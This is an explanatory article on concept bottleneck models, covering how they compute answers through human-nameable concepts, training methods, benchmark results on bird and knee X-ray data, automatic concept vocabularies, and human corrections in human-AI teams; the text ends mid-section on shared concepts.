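# Concept bottleneck models in human-AI teams: shared concepts, corrections and image retrieval

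## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first estimates whether certain features that a person can name, called concepts, are present in the input, and then computes the answer from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be "striped chest" and "white throat", and the answer a species. For a knee X-ray, they might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer a grade of arthritis. Most image classifiers instead compute the answer from pixels through layers of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a radiologist who disagrees with the grade can accept or reject it but has no intermediate estimates to discuss.

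Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, with that radiologist in mind. She might want to know whether the joint space counted as too narrow, or what the grade would be if the apparent bone spur were only an image artefact. The literature has grown quickly since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than a hundred works, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Most of this research concerns classification, but an image search can also use the same intermediate step of concepts.

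### From concepts to an answer

A CBM computes y = f(g(x)), where x is the input, such as a photograph. The concept predictor g turns x into a list of k scores, one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns those scores into the answer y. In practice, g is usually a large neural network, while f is small, often a single weighted sum. Knab and colleagues call this selective interpretability, because a person can follow the computation from the concepts to the answer, but g is as opaque as any other deep network.

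A concept score can be soft or hard. A soft score is a number that shows how likely the concept is to be present, such as 0.8 for "white throat". A hard score is either 0 or 1.

Take an invented model that tells apart two species of sparrow, A and B, from three concepts. Its label predictor is a logistic regression, so the weighted sum gives the log-odds of A against B (the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B):

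log-odds = 2.0 × striped chest + 1.0 × white throat − 1.5 × crested head − 1.0

Stripes and a white throat count towards A, a crest counts towards B, and a bird with none of the three scores −1.0, which favours B. For one photograph, the concept predictor returns 0.1 for striped chest, 0.8 for white throat and 0.3 for crested head. The sum is 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.45 − 1.0 = −0.45. This gives species A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.45), or 0.39, so the model answers B.

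A person looking at the same photograph sees clear stripes on the chest, so they change the incorrect score of 0.1 to 1. The model reruns only the last step, not the concept predictor. The new total is 2.0 + 0.8 − 0.45 − 1.0 = 1.35, a probability of 0.79, and the answer changes to A. Replacing a predicted concept score in this way, so that the model recomputes its answer, is called an intervention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a similar case, in which a bird is classified wrongly until a user switches "striped chest" on.

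A user can also work out from the formula how much each score affects the answer. If the other two scores stay the same, the answer becomes A once the chest score passes 0.325. Raising only the throat score to 1 would leave the log-odds at −0.25, so the answer would still be B. Lowering only the crest score to 0 would bring the log-odds to exactly zero, a tie. The user can try a value without believing it, to see whether the answer depends on it. Koh and colleagues count such what-if questions among the main uses of the design.

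An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the bird itself, and it does not imply anything about cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, in which case inducing swelling in a patient would not alter the disease. A model can still use swelling as evidence, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the predicted grade.

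Some label predictors take as input the raw output of g before its conversion into a probability (the logit), and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". The user still answers yes or no, but the designer chooses the number used for each answer.

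### What makes it a bottleneck

The bottleneck is the list of k concept scores. By design, the label predictor receives only these scores, not the image.

Two similar-looking designs lack this property. In the first, a network predicts the concepts and the species side by side from a shared internal layer. The user sees the same list of concepts, but changing an entry does not change the species, because the species prediction does not depend on the list. In the second, the label predictor receives both the concept scores and the image. Changing a score then has some effect, but the image is a side channel, a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. If the user sets "striped chest" to 1, the image may still contribute evidence of a plain chest. Koh and colleagues rule out both designs for interventions on a single concept, although they grant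 that a side channel could help when the list of concepts is incomplete.

The concept set is often incomplete, but the design assumes that once the concepts c are known, the input x adds no information about the label y, which statisticians write as y ⊥ x | c. With hard scores, three yes-or-no concepts allow eight combinations, so the model can distinguish at most eight groups of birds, however good its concept predictor. Two hundred species need at least eight concepts, and in practice many more, because the features of real species don't form an efficient binary code. Knab and colleagues note that if the concepts do not suffice, either the missing information is lost and accuracy falls, or it passes through the scores themselves, which is called leakage. Because of leakage, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) dispute the word "bottleneck" in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept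 Bottleneck Models*.

### Three ways to train it

Training in the original form requires examples with both the correct concept values, written c\*, and the correct label, y\*. No one has to supply concept values once the model is in use. The concept loss L_C measures the error between a predicted score and the true concept value, and the task loss L_Y measures the error between the predicted answer and the true label. For yes-or-no questions, both are normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true value. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses, with all sums running over the training examples.

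- **Independent training** fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c\*), and the label predictor minimises Σ L_Y(f(c\*), y\*). The label predictor learns from true concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones.
- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, holds it fixed, and then fits f on its output, minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y\*).
- **Joint training** fits both at once, minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y\*) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ\*)], where j runs over the concepts and λ is a positive weight that the designer sets.

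Suppose the sparrow belongs to species A and its true concept values are 1 for stripes, 1 for white throat and 0 for crest. In independent training, f receives exactly those values. The log-odds are 2.0, the probability of A is 0.88 and the task loss is 0.13, so there is little to adjust. In sequential training, f receives g's scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of A is 0.39 and the loss is 0.94. If g misses stripes often, training will shrink the weight on that score and shift it to concepts that g detects more reliably. This is sensible while the model works alone, but less obviously so once a person starts entering correct values, because f has learned to discount a score that is now reliable.

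In joint training, the task loss also changes g, so a concept score can move in whatever direction improves the species prediction. Only the concept loss, weighted by λ, keeps the score tied to the concept it is named after. For this sparrow the three concept losses are 2.30, 0.22 and 0.36, which add up to 2.88. With λ = 1 they make up about 75% of the total loss. With λ = 0.01 they make up about 3%, so training does little to correct the chest score unless the correction also improves the species prediction. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose scores need not match the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high on held-out data, which was 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

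A concept bottleneck model doesn't need a special architecture. Koh and colleagues took existing image networks, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added the concept loss.

### Attribute classifiers before 2020

The idea is older than the name. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age, hair colour or eyeglasses to help decide whether two photographs show the same person. They ran the classifiers on both faces and gave the two lists of scores to a final classifier, which made the decision. This lowered the error rate on a standard benchmark by almost 24% relative to the best earlier method. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used 85 animal attributes to recognise animals that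 were missing from the training images. A system that can detect the attributes can recognise such an animal if somebody has listed which attributes it has.

In *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, Branson and colleagues (2010) had people answer questions about the features of a bird in a photograph, and combined the answers with the output of a vision algorithm to name the species. In a CBM, the model usually proposes the feature values instead, and the person points out any that are wrong. Both approaches rely on people to judge the features, which someone may well be able to do without knowing the species.

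Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, treat the 2020 term as a label for this longer line of work. By 2020, neural networks trained to go directly from pixels to answers had overtaken the attribute models in accuracy, and researchers had come to assume that reasoning through named features made models less accurate. Koh and colleagues set out to measure this loss of accuracy with modern networks. They also studied interventions systematically, which they say nobody had done before.

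### The bird dataset and its labels

Much of the evidence on CBMs comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts annotated every photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape, with one worker per annotation. The annotations are noisy. For two birds of the same species, one worker may report a red belly and another a rufous (reddish-brown) one.

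Koh and colleagues cleaned the data by majority vote within each species. If the workers marked more than half the crows in the data as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, and the remaining 112 became the common standard set of concepts.

The vote removes noise, but it also gives every photograph of a species the same labels, whatever the photograph shows. Males, females and young birds of one species can look different, and the relevant part of a bird may be hidden. Bogani and colleagues mention a bird photographed from behind that is still labelled as having a striped breast. For their own experiment, they hand-picked images in which every concept was visible. Concept accuracy on CUB therefore measures agreement with what is typical of the species, so a person who reports exactly what the picture shows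 can be marked wrong. Because the species determines all 112 labels, a concept predictor can also, in principle, get "striped chest" right by recognising the species from its beak.

The knee X-ray data are better in this respect because radiologists graded the disease and assessed the concepts for each image, so two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts. Koh and colleagues took the X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of knee arthritis. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people, each observation being one knee at one visit. They removed concepts that were almost always absent, which left ten covering bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee.

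### Accuracy in the 2020 experiments

For birds, Koh and colleagues reported task accuracy (how often the final answer is right) and concept accuracy (how often the concepts are right). For knees, where the grade and concepts are both values on a scale, they reported the root-mean-square error, for which lower is better. The knee grade runs from 0 to 3, and the concepts are in units of their standard deviation, so always guessing the average would give a concept error of about 1. The "standard" network has the same architecture as the bottleneck model but trains on the final answer alone.

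| Model | Birds: species accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy | Knees: error in grade | Knees: error in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 82.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

On knees, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the standard network. On birds, it lowered accuracy by nearly seven percentage points with sequential training and about two and a half with joint training. Koh and colleagues describe the models as comparable to standard ones, which seems fair for the knees and the joint bird model but rather generous for the other two bird models. As a further control, they trained a network that learned the concepts alongside the task but did not have to route its answer through them. It reached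 83.8% on birds, better than the standard network, so concept labels are useful for training even without a bottleneck. The joint model, trained with the same labels, scored 3.7 points lower than this control.

With a concept accuracy of 97% over 112 concepts, a model gets three or four concepts wrong on an average photograph. A person can correct these errors, but has to search a long list to find them.

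The bottleneck had some advantages that the table does not show. On knees, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network, though there was no comparable saving on birds. Koh and colleagues also tested the models on misleading backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, using one type of scene per species during training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. A cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path now appeared in a coffee shop. The standard network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. They explain that several species share each concept, so black wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds during training and the background is a poor clue to them. They add that the advantage depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, and is not guaranteed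 in general.

For a simple case they could derive when the detour through concepts should pay. Suppose that the input is normally distributed in d dimensions, that each of the k concepts is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ_C², and that the label is in turn a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck model, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

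((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With ten concepts, a thousand input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the bound is 0.1. A small set of cleanly labeled concepts makes a hard problem easier to learn. The formula assumes linear relationships that don't hold for real images, so it is at most a rough guide, but it suggests spending effort on concept labels when the final labels are noisier.

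All these figures are for networks from 2020, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists lower accuracy than opaque models among the design's fundamental limitations.

### Explanations made after the decision

Many methods are meant to explain a finished model without changing how it works. The best known produce saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. For the misclassified sparrow, a saliency map might highlight the chest. The person would then know where the evidence came from, but not whether the network detected stripes there, and would have no entry to correct.

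Other methods made for finished models do use named concepts. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the internal activations of a network that never trained on it. Concept activation vectors, which Knab and colleagues discuss as the main example, look for a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to a concept and test how sensitive the output is to it. These methods can find a concept only if the network happened to learn it. When Koh and colleagues probed their standard bird network, the probes were wrong on 9.3% of concept labels, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model can get a low error rate by mostly reporting absence. The F1 score is more informative because it gives no credit for correctly reporting an absence, and it was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck.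 On knees, the concept error was 0.68 for the probes and roughly 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

Even a probe that accurately predicts "striped chest" from a model's activations would not do what a CBM does. Koh and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to change those activations to alter that one concept without affecting the others. The model also doesn't use the probe's output to make its decision. In a CBM, the concept scores are the only input to the last step, so they determine the answer. But a CBM's scores are not automatically more likely than a probe's to measure the concepts they are named after.

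### Human-AI teams and complementarity

In this literature, a human-AI team is a person and a model that work on the same decision, usually with the person making the final choice. A basic test of the team is whether the person does better with the model than without it. Complementarity is a stricter test, which requires the team to be more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, participants without help classified 73% of the birds correctly. The experimenters chose the birds so that the model was right on 80%. Participants who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, slightly less than they would have scored by copying it every time. Participants who could see and change the concepts reached 83%, higher than both the unaided participants and the model. This result meets the definition of complementarity, but the study's statistical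 tests compare groups of participants with one another, not with the model's 80%.

How much a human-AI team can improve on the model alone depends on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the model's. If the model identifies 80 of 100 birds correctly and the person identifies 73, they might both be right on 60. The person is then right on 13 birds that the model gets wrong, and a team that always knew whom to follow would reach 93. But if the model also gets all 73 of the person's birds right, choosing between their answers can't raise the team's score above 80. Even when the person could correct many of the model's mistakes, the team can do worse than the model alone, because the person may overrule it on birds it got right.

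A bare answer gives the person no hint whether the model is right about a particular bird. Concepts are supposed to help by giving the person something to check that takes less expertise than the decision itself. Wing colour, for example, is easier to judge than species. If the model has only missed the stripes, a person who knows nothing about sparrows can correct that concept, which can produce a right answer that neither had at first. Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved accuracy substantially, but they simulated the corrections using the dataset's own labels instead of a person's judgments. They took the knee results as a hint that a radiologist and a model might together outperform either alone, and said that showing this would take careful studies with people.

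## Where the concepts come from

The bird and knee models of 2020 used concept labels that people had already made. Most image collections have no such labels, so anyone building a CBM for a new task needs a list of concepts (the vocabulary) and labels showing which of them apply to each training image. Experts can provide both. Alternatively, a language model can write the list while an image model does the labelling, or a program can look for recurring patterns inside a trained network and name them afterwards. Tapli and colleagues call methods that fix the list in advance top-down, and methods that derive it from the images bottom-up. The choice of method affects whoever later works with the model, because they can correct only the concepts on the list.

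### Vocabularies from experts

Medical specialists often already have a suitable vocabulary. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as concepts a clinician might propose for identifying melanoma. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues released SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images labeled with 48 clinical concepts that two dermatologists chose. Dermatologists using a model trained on such labels see terms they already use and can check against the image.

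Labelling the concepts takes expert time. With 48 concepts, every thousand images require 48,000 judgements. Crowdworkers gave about 3.7 million answers to annotate CUB, but few crowdworkers could judge a skin lesion. When a concept is added, annotators also have to return to images they have already labelled.

An expert's list may also suit the model badly. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that concepts fixed in advance may not predict the answer well enough, or may be impossible to learn from the available images. They add that a network may use features that experts have never named. Their example is the chess program AlphaZero. Other researchers extracted concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters.

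### Lists from a language model

The easiest way to get a vocabulary is to ask a large language model which visual features help to recognise each class, then filter the replies. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, then estimates how well each phrase fits each image. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It turns each image and each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both. Matching images and phrases should get similar embeddings.

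Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe several methods that build on this. The basic score for concept j is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

s_j(x) = E_img(x) · E_text(t_j) / (‖E_img(x)‖ ‖E_text(t_j)‖)

Here x is the image, t_j is the phrase, and E_img and E_text are CLIP's image and text encoders. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Tapli and colleagues subtract the mean score over the training images and divide by the standard deviation.

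Standardising the scores can change which concept ranks higher. Suppose a sparrow photograph scores 0.27 for "striped chest" and 0.29 for "white throat" (invented numbers). If the training photographs average 0.24 for "striped chest" and 0.30 for "white throat", both with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standardised scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The photograph scores higher than average for stripes and slightly lower than average for a white throat. These scores are not probabilities, so the designer again has to choose the value that stands for "present".

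The methods differ in what they do with the scores:

- **Post-hoc CBMs** keep an existing image network unchanged and add a concept layer and a final classifier. With CLIP as the network, the similarity scores can serve as the concept layer. For other networks, the designer can learn each concept from example images in a separate labelled collection.
- **LaBo**, short for "Language in a Bottle", also feeds CLIP's similarities directly into a linear classifier, so CLIP has to run every time someone uses the model.
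- **Label-free CBM** trains a concept layer on another image network to reproduce CLIP's similarities. CLIP is then no longer needed after training.
- **VLG-CBM** replaces the similarities with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. The boxes help to discard doubtful detections, and they tie each label to a place in the image.

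None of these methods needs a person to label concepts. The designer can also supply the list, so a haematologist could write down the cell features she cares about and get scores for them without annotating any slides. The methods can still take a lot of computing time. De Santis and colleagues estimated that using Grounding DINO to check every concept on every image would take about 300 GPU-days for ImageNet, a standard dataset of about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes.

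The original VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned it, which avoids much of the work of checking every image for every concept. But if every positive example of "striped chest" comes from one species, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

Language models also generate concepts that no one can see in a picture. For a set of skin-lesion images, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the generated concepts. A person can't verify the first from a photograph, and the second does not occur in the data, but CLIP still returns a similarity score for both.

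Tapli and colleagues propose a way to test a vocabulary before any training. They convert an image's standardised concept scores into proportions p_j that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all score about the same, as tends to happen when the list is unrelated to the images. The test can reveal an irrelevant list, but the entropy could also be low because CLIP gave high scores to a few concepts that don't fit the image.

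### Concepts from inside a trained network

A network that already classifies birds well must have picked up features that distinguish them. The difficulty is that single units inside it often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these features. It takes the first network's activations a, converts them into a new list h in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimises

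‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where â is the reconstruction, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h, and λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros. If this works, each entry of h responds to one recognisable feature, but the feature has no name yet.

Discover-then-Name, a method from 2024, applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP and gives each entry the name whose text embedding is closest to it. The entries then serve as concept scores. This takes few resources, but the designer can't specify the vocabulary in advance. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from CLIP, but has a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text) name each entry from the images that activate it most. A language model then grades the concepts, and the method discards those with low grades.

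De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, start with a network trained for the task. They remove autoencoder entries that hardly affect the network's predictions. For each remaining entry, they show OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. GPT-4.1 gives the entry a short name, but is not allowed to use the name of a class. The researchers then merge names that mean nearly the same thing.

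Each name is a guess about what the autoencoder entry detects, so GPT-4.1 checks up to a thousand images per concept, in grids of 25, and marks which ones show the named feature. A new concept layer is trained on these labels, and then a linear classifier is trained on the layer's outputs, as in the sequential training of the original CBM. This should tie each concept's score to its name more closely than using the autoencoder entry directly, to the extent that GPT-4.1 labels the images correctly.

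Naming cost about $0.02 per concept and labelling about $0.14. That comes to roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts, plus the computing time for training.

De Santis and colleagues keep explanations short by controlling how many concepts account for most of a decision. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. They count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach at least 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 5.0, 3.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three account for 9.6 out of 10, so the count is three. They average this count over images and classes and set the average to five. The count for a particular image can be higher, although MIT News describes the model as restricted to five concepts per prediction.

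At that setting the model named 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On skin lesions the figures were 72.8% and 79.4%, and on ImageNet 72.2% and 76.2%. Label-free CBM reached 58.1%, 61.4% and 62.2% under the same limit, so concepts from the network itself seem more useful to the classifier. It is harder to tell whether they are more useful to a person. De Santis and colleagues found that the new concept layer predicted its concepts well, but they tested it against further labels from GPT-4.1, and they acknowledge that such a test shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. Some concept names were also doubtful. A few for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting had changed how the skin around the mole looked.

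Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, postpone the naming until they have decided which concepts to keep. They train an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", and build up the bottleneck one concept at a time from a large pool of autoencoder features. In each round they find the images on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Features active in those regions become candidates. Each candidate j gets the score

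‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists its activation on every image and R holds the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts do not yet explain. The highest score wins, and the next round begins. In one run on ten easy classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain feature that improved the recognition of chainsaws.

Having fewer concepts left makes it practical for a program to test each name, for example by editing an image and checking whether the feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names, and list such verification as future work. They also note that the method copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, the bottleneck will select a water concept. The name of that concept may be accurate, so checking names may not reveal the mistake.

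A bottom-up method may also fail to find a concept that the user needs. A framework described by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) addresses this by combining the features that a sparse autoencoder finds with concepts that users require.

### Comparing automatic concepts with human labels

A person can make sensible corrections only if "striped chest" means roughly the same to them as it does in the training labels. Debole and colleagues tested this on three datasets with reference labels, which were CUB, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts) and Shapes3d (computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts). They used the same vocabulary for every method so that any difference would come from the labelling.

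They measured precision, the share of "present" labels that were right, and recall, the share of truly present concepts that the model found. On birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall, while CLIP reached only 53% and 58%. On faces, LLaVA, a multimodal language model, did best, with 69% and 67%. On the generated objects, CLIP did best, with 32% and 30%. Colours and shapes are simple concepts, but Debole and colleagues suspect that scores were low because the artificial pictures were too unlike the photographs in the models' training data.

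Grounding DINO's result on birds may be partly due to VLG-CBM searching only in images of the assigned classes, since on CUB the species determines the correct labels. All the labellers compared here were fairly small, and Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might do better, at a higher cost.

The resulting CBMs often gave good answers anyway. On Shapes3d, where the task was to spot a red pill-shaped object, Label-free CBM achieved an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on the correct concept labels, but its concepts were far less accurate and much more mixed up with one another. On faces, all the automatic models matched or beat the ordinary CBM at the task, but all had less accurate concepts. Leakage can produce this pattern, so a model's accuracy is not evidence that its vocabulary is good. Tapli and colleagues got more than 85% accuracy on a hundred ImageNet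 classes using random strings of letters as the "concepts".

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for a test that such a model would fail. They used synthetic images of single objects, where each class is a known combination of shape, colour and texture, such as "red striped square". They let each model learn its final classifier as usual, then replaced that classifier with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes.

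| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free CBM with CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free CBM with DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
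| VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last column matters most for a human partner. Someone who knows exactly what defines each class and reasons correctly from the concepts VLG-CBM displays would be right about 4% of the time, hardly better than guessing among 36 classes. The model's own classifier is always right because it has learned what the misnamed scores indicate. The 85% concept accuracy is misleading because most concepts are absent from most images, and Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the ones that were present.

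The row with random errors shows that labels do not have to be perfect. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when errors do no harm:

E[(c̃(x) − c\*(x)) ⊗ f(x)] = 0

In this formula, c̃(x) is the automatic label, c\*(x) is the true one, and f(x) is the network's activations for the image. The product pairs every concept's error with every activation, and E takes the average over all images. Errors unrelated to the image's content tend to cancel out. But if a vision-language model labels every image containing water as "boat", the errors don't cancel out, and the concept layer learns to detect water.

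Schmalwasser and colleagues propose the correlation between errors and activations as a practical measure, but it has to be read together with the number of errors. By correlation alone, Grounding DINO was slightly the best of the three labellers (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although the model trained on its labels did by far the worst under the correct rule. Calculating either the correlation or the number of errors also requires true concept labels, which a designer in this position lacks.

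A designer who learns concepts from a separate image collection can check how well they are likely to transfer to the new task without any concept labels from that task. The designer trains a classifier to tell the collection's images from the new task's images. If the classifier's error rate is ε, then 2(1 − 2ε) estimates how different the two sets are, from 0 when the classifier is guessing to 2 when it is always right. In the synthetic experiments, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors in predicting the concepts on the new images.

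### Adding a few human labels

If the automatic labels are wrong in systematic ways, a small number of human labels might correct them. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) kept the image embeddings of a pretrained model but discarded its predictions of which concepts are present. Experts label some images, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values from nearby examples, extends those labels to the rest. A labelled image's influence on a new one falls with the distance between their embeddings, in proportion to exp(−distance²/2ρ²), where the range ρ is learned in training. The method, called VH-CBM, also estimates its own uncertainty, which the researchers used to choose which concepts to have labelled next.

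The labelled set started at 40 images and grew by 60 at a time to 340. Those 340 images were 0.7% of the training images for Shapes3d, 1.4% for faces, 4.8% for skin lesions and 7% for birds. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3d | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
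| VH-CBM with CLIP embeddings, 340 labelled images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary CBM, all images labelled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The skin lesion dataset is the most informative case, because medicine is where people most want to use CBMs and where labels are expensive. The three automatic models detected the concepts little better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC between 0.50 and 0.57. ROC-AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.50. With 340 labelled images, VH-CBM reached 0.88, close to the 0.91 of the fully labelled CBM. However, the seven concepts in this dataset are types of lesion, and the task is to predict whether the lesion is malignant. Recognising the types takes much the same expertise as the diagnosis, so they are poor examples of concepts a less expert partner could check.

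VH-CBM's scores were also much better calibrated, meaning a concept with a score of 0.8 was present about 80% of the time. A user could therefore treat a middling score as a reason to look at the image.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the human labels themselves. With embeddings from DINOv3, a newer image model, a simple linear classifier trained on 340 labelled images did at least as well as the Gaussian process on faces and skin lesions. But labelling even 340 images can take about 38,000 judgements, if someone answers all 112 questions about each bird.

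### How many concepts a person can use

Designers have good reason to want a long list of concepts, because more concepts can distinguish more classes. Generated vocabularies for CUB contain as many as ten thousand entries. In their 2025 comparison, Debole and colleagues found that the automatic models scored lower than in their original publications when restricted to the 112 standard concepts. They suspect that a long list preserves more information about the answer even if the individual concepts mean little.

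In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred explanations with 32 concepts or fewer. The standard CUB set has more than three times that many, and SkinCon has 48.

Some of the excess is repetition, which a program can remove. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) merge generated concepts that respond to the same images in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. They report accuracy gains of 1.0 to 7.4% over earlier methods on eleven datasets, with significantly fewer concepts. Stammer and colleagues needed an average of 145 concepts over six image datasets to come within half a percentage point of the teacher. When they added concepts at random, they used an average of 231 and still fell about two points short.

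Even 145 is far more than 32, but a user does not need to see the whole vocabulary at once. Stammer and colleagues train the final classifier to work with any number of concepts, add them in the order they were discovered, and stop adding them once the classifier is confident enough. Two concepts were enough to identify one gorilla with over 90% confidence, while a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%. On three of the datasets, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the full set's accuracy, but skin lesions took 135.

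Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, let the user decide which concepts the model uses. They grouped the 112 yes-or-no attributes of CUB into 28 broader concepts, so that "wing colour" is one concept instead of a separate question for each colour. During training they hid a random selection of concepts from the label predictor each time. The predictor also received a list of which ones were hidden, because otherwise it could not distinguish a hidden concept from an absent one. The trained model accepts any subset of concepts without retraining, so a user can choose to use fewer concepts or exclude one, such as a person's sex, from the decision.

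A program can also choose the subset for each image. It starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the answer, measured by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. This accounts for overlap between concepts, such as when belly colour and wing colour are each a good clue to the species but usually go together, so the second adds little to the first. With this procedure, the model reached its best accuracy on birds using six of the 28 concepts.

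Barker and colleagues collected 900 selections of concepts, each for one bird photograph. Participants varied in how many concepts they wanted and tended to favour ones that were less informative for the model. This may be partly because a photograph doesn't show how strongly two features go together across 200 species. But the calculation of informativeness also ignores how easy a concept is to judge. A participant who passed over an informative beak shape because the beak was in shadow may have chosen well, since users can't correct a concept they can't see.

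## Whether a concept score means what its name says

Someone who changes "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1 assumes that the number measures stripes on the chest. The score is named after the labels it was trained to match, and a network can match those labels without detecting stripes. If every striped species in the training photographs has a short beak and no other species does, a short-beak detector matches the labels as well as a stripe detector, and the two have the same concept accuracy.

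### When a person and a model share a concept

A person and a model share a concept if the model's score for that concept changes when the named feature changes, and doesn't change otherwise. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat interpretability as a causal question of this kind. For example, painting over the stripes in a photograph of a sparrow should lower the score for "striped chest", but lengthening the beak or replacing the branch should not change it.

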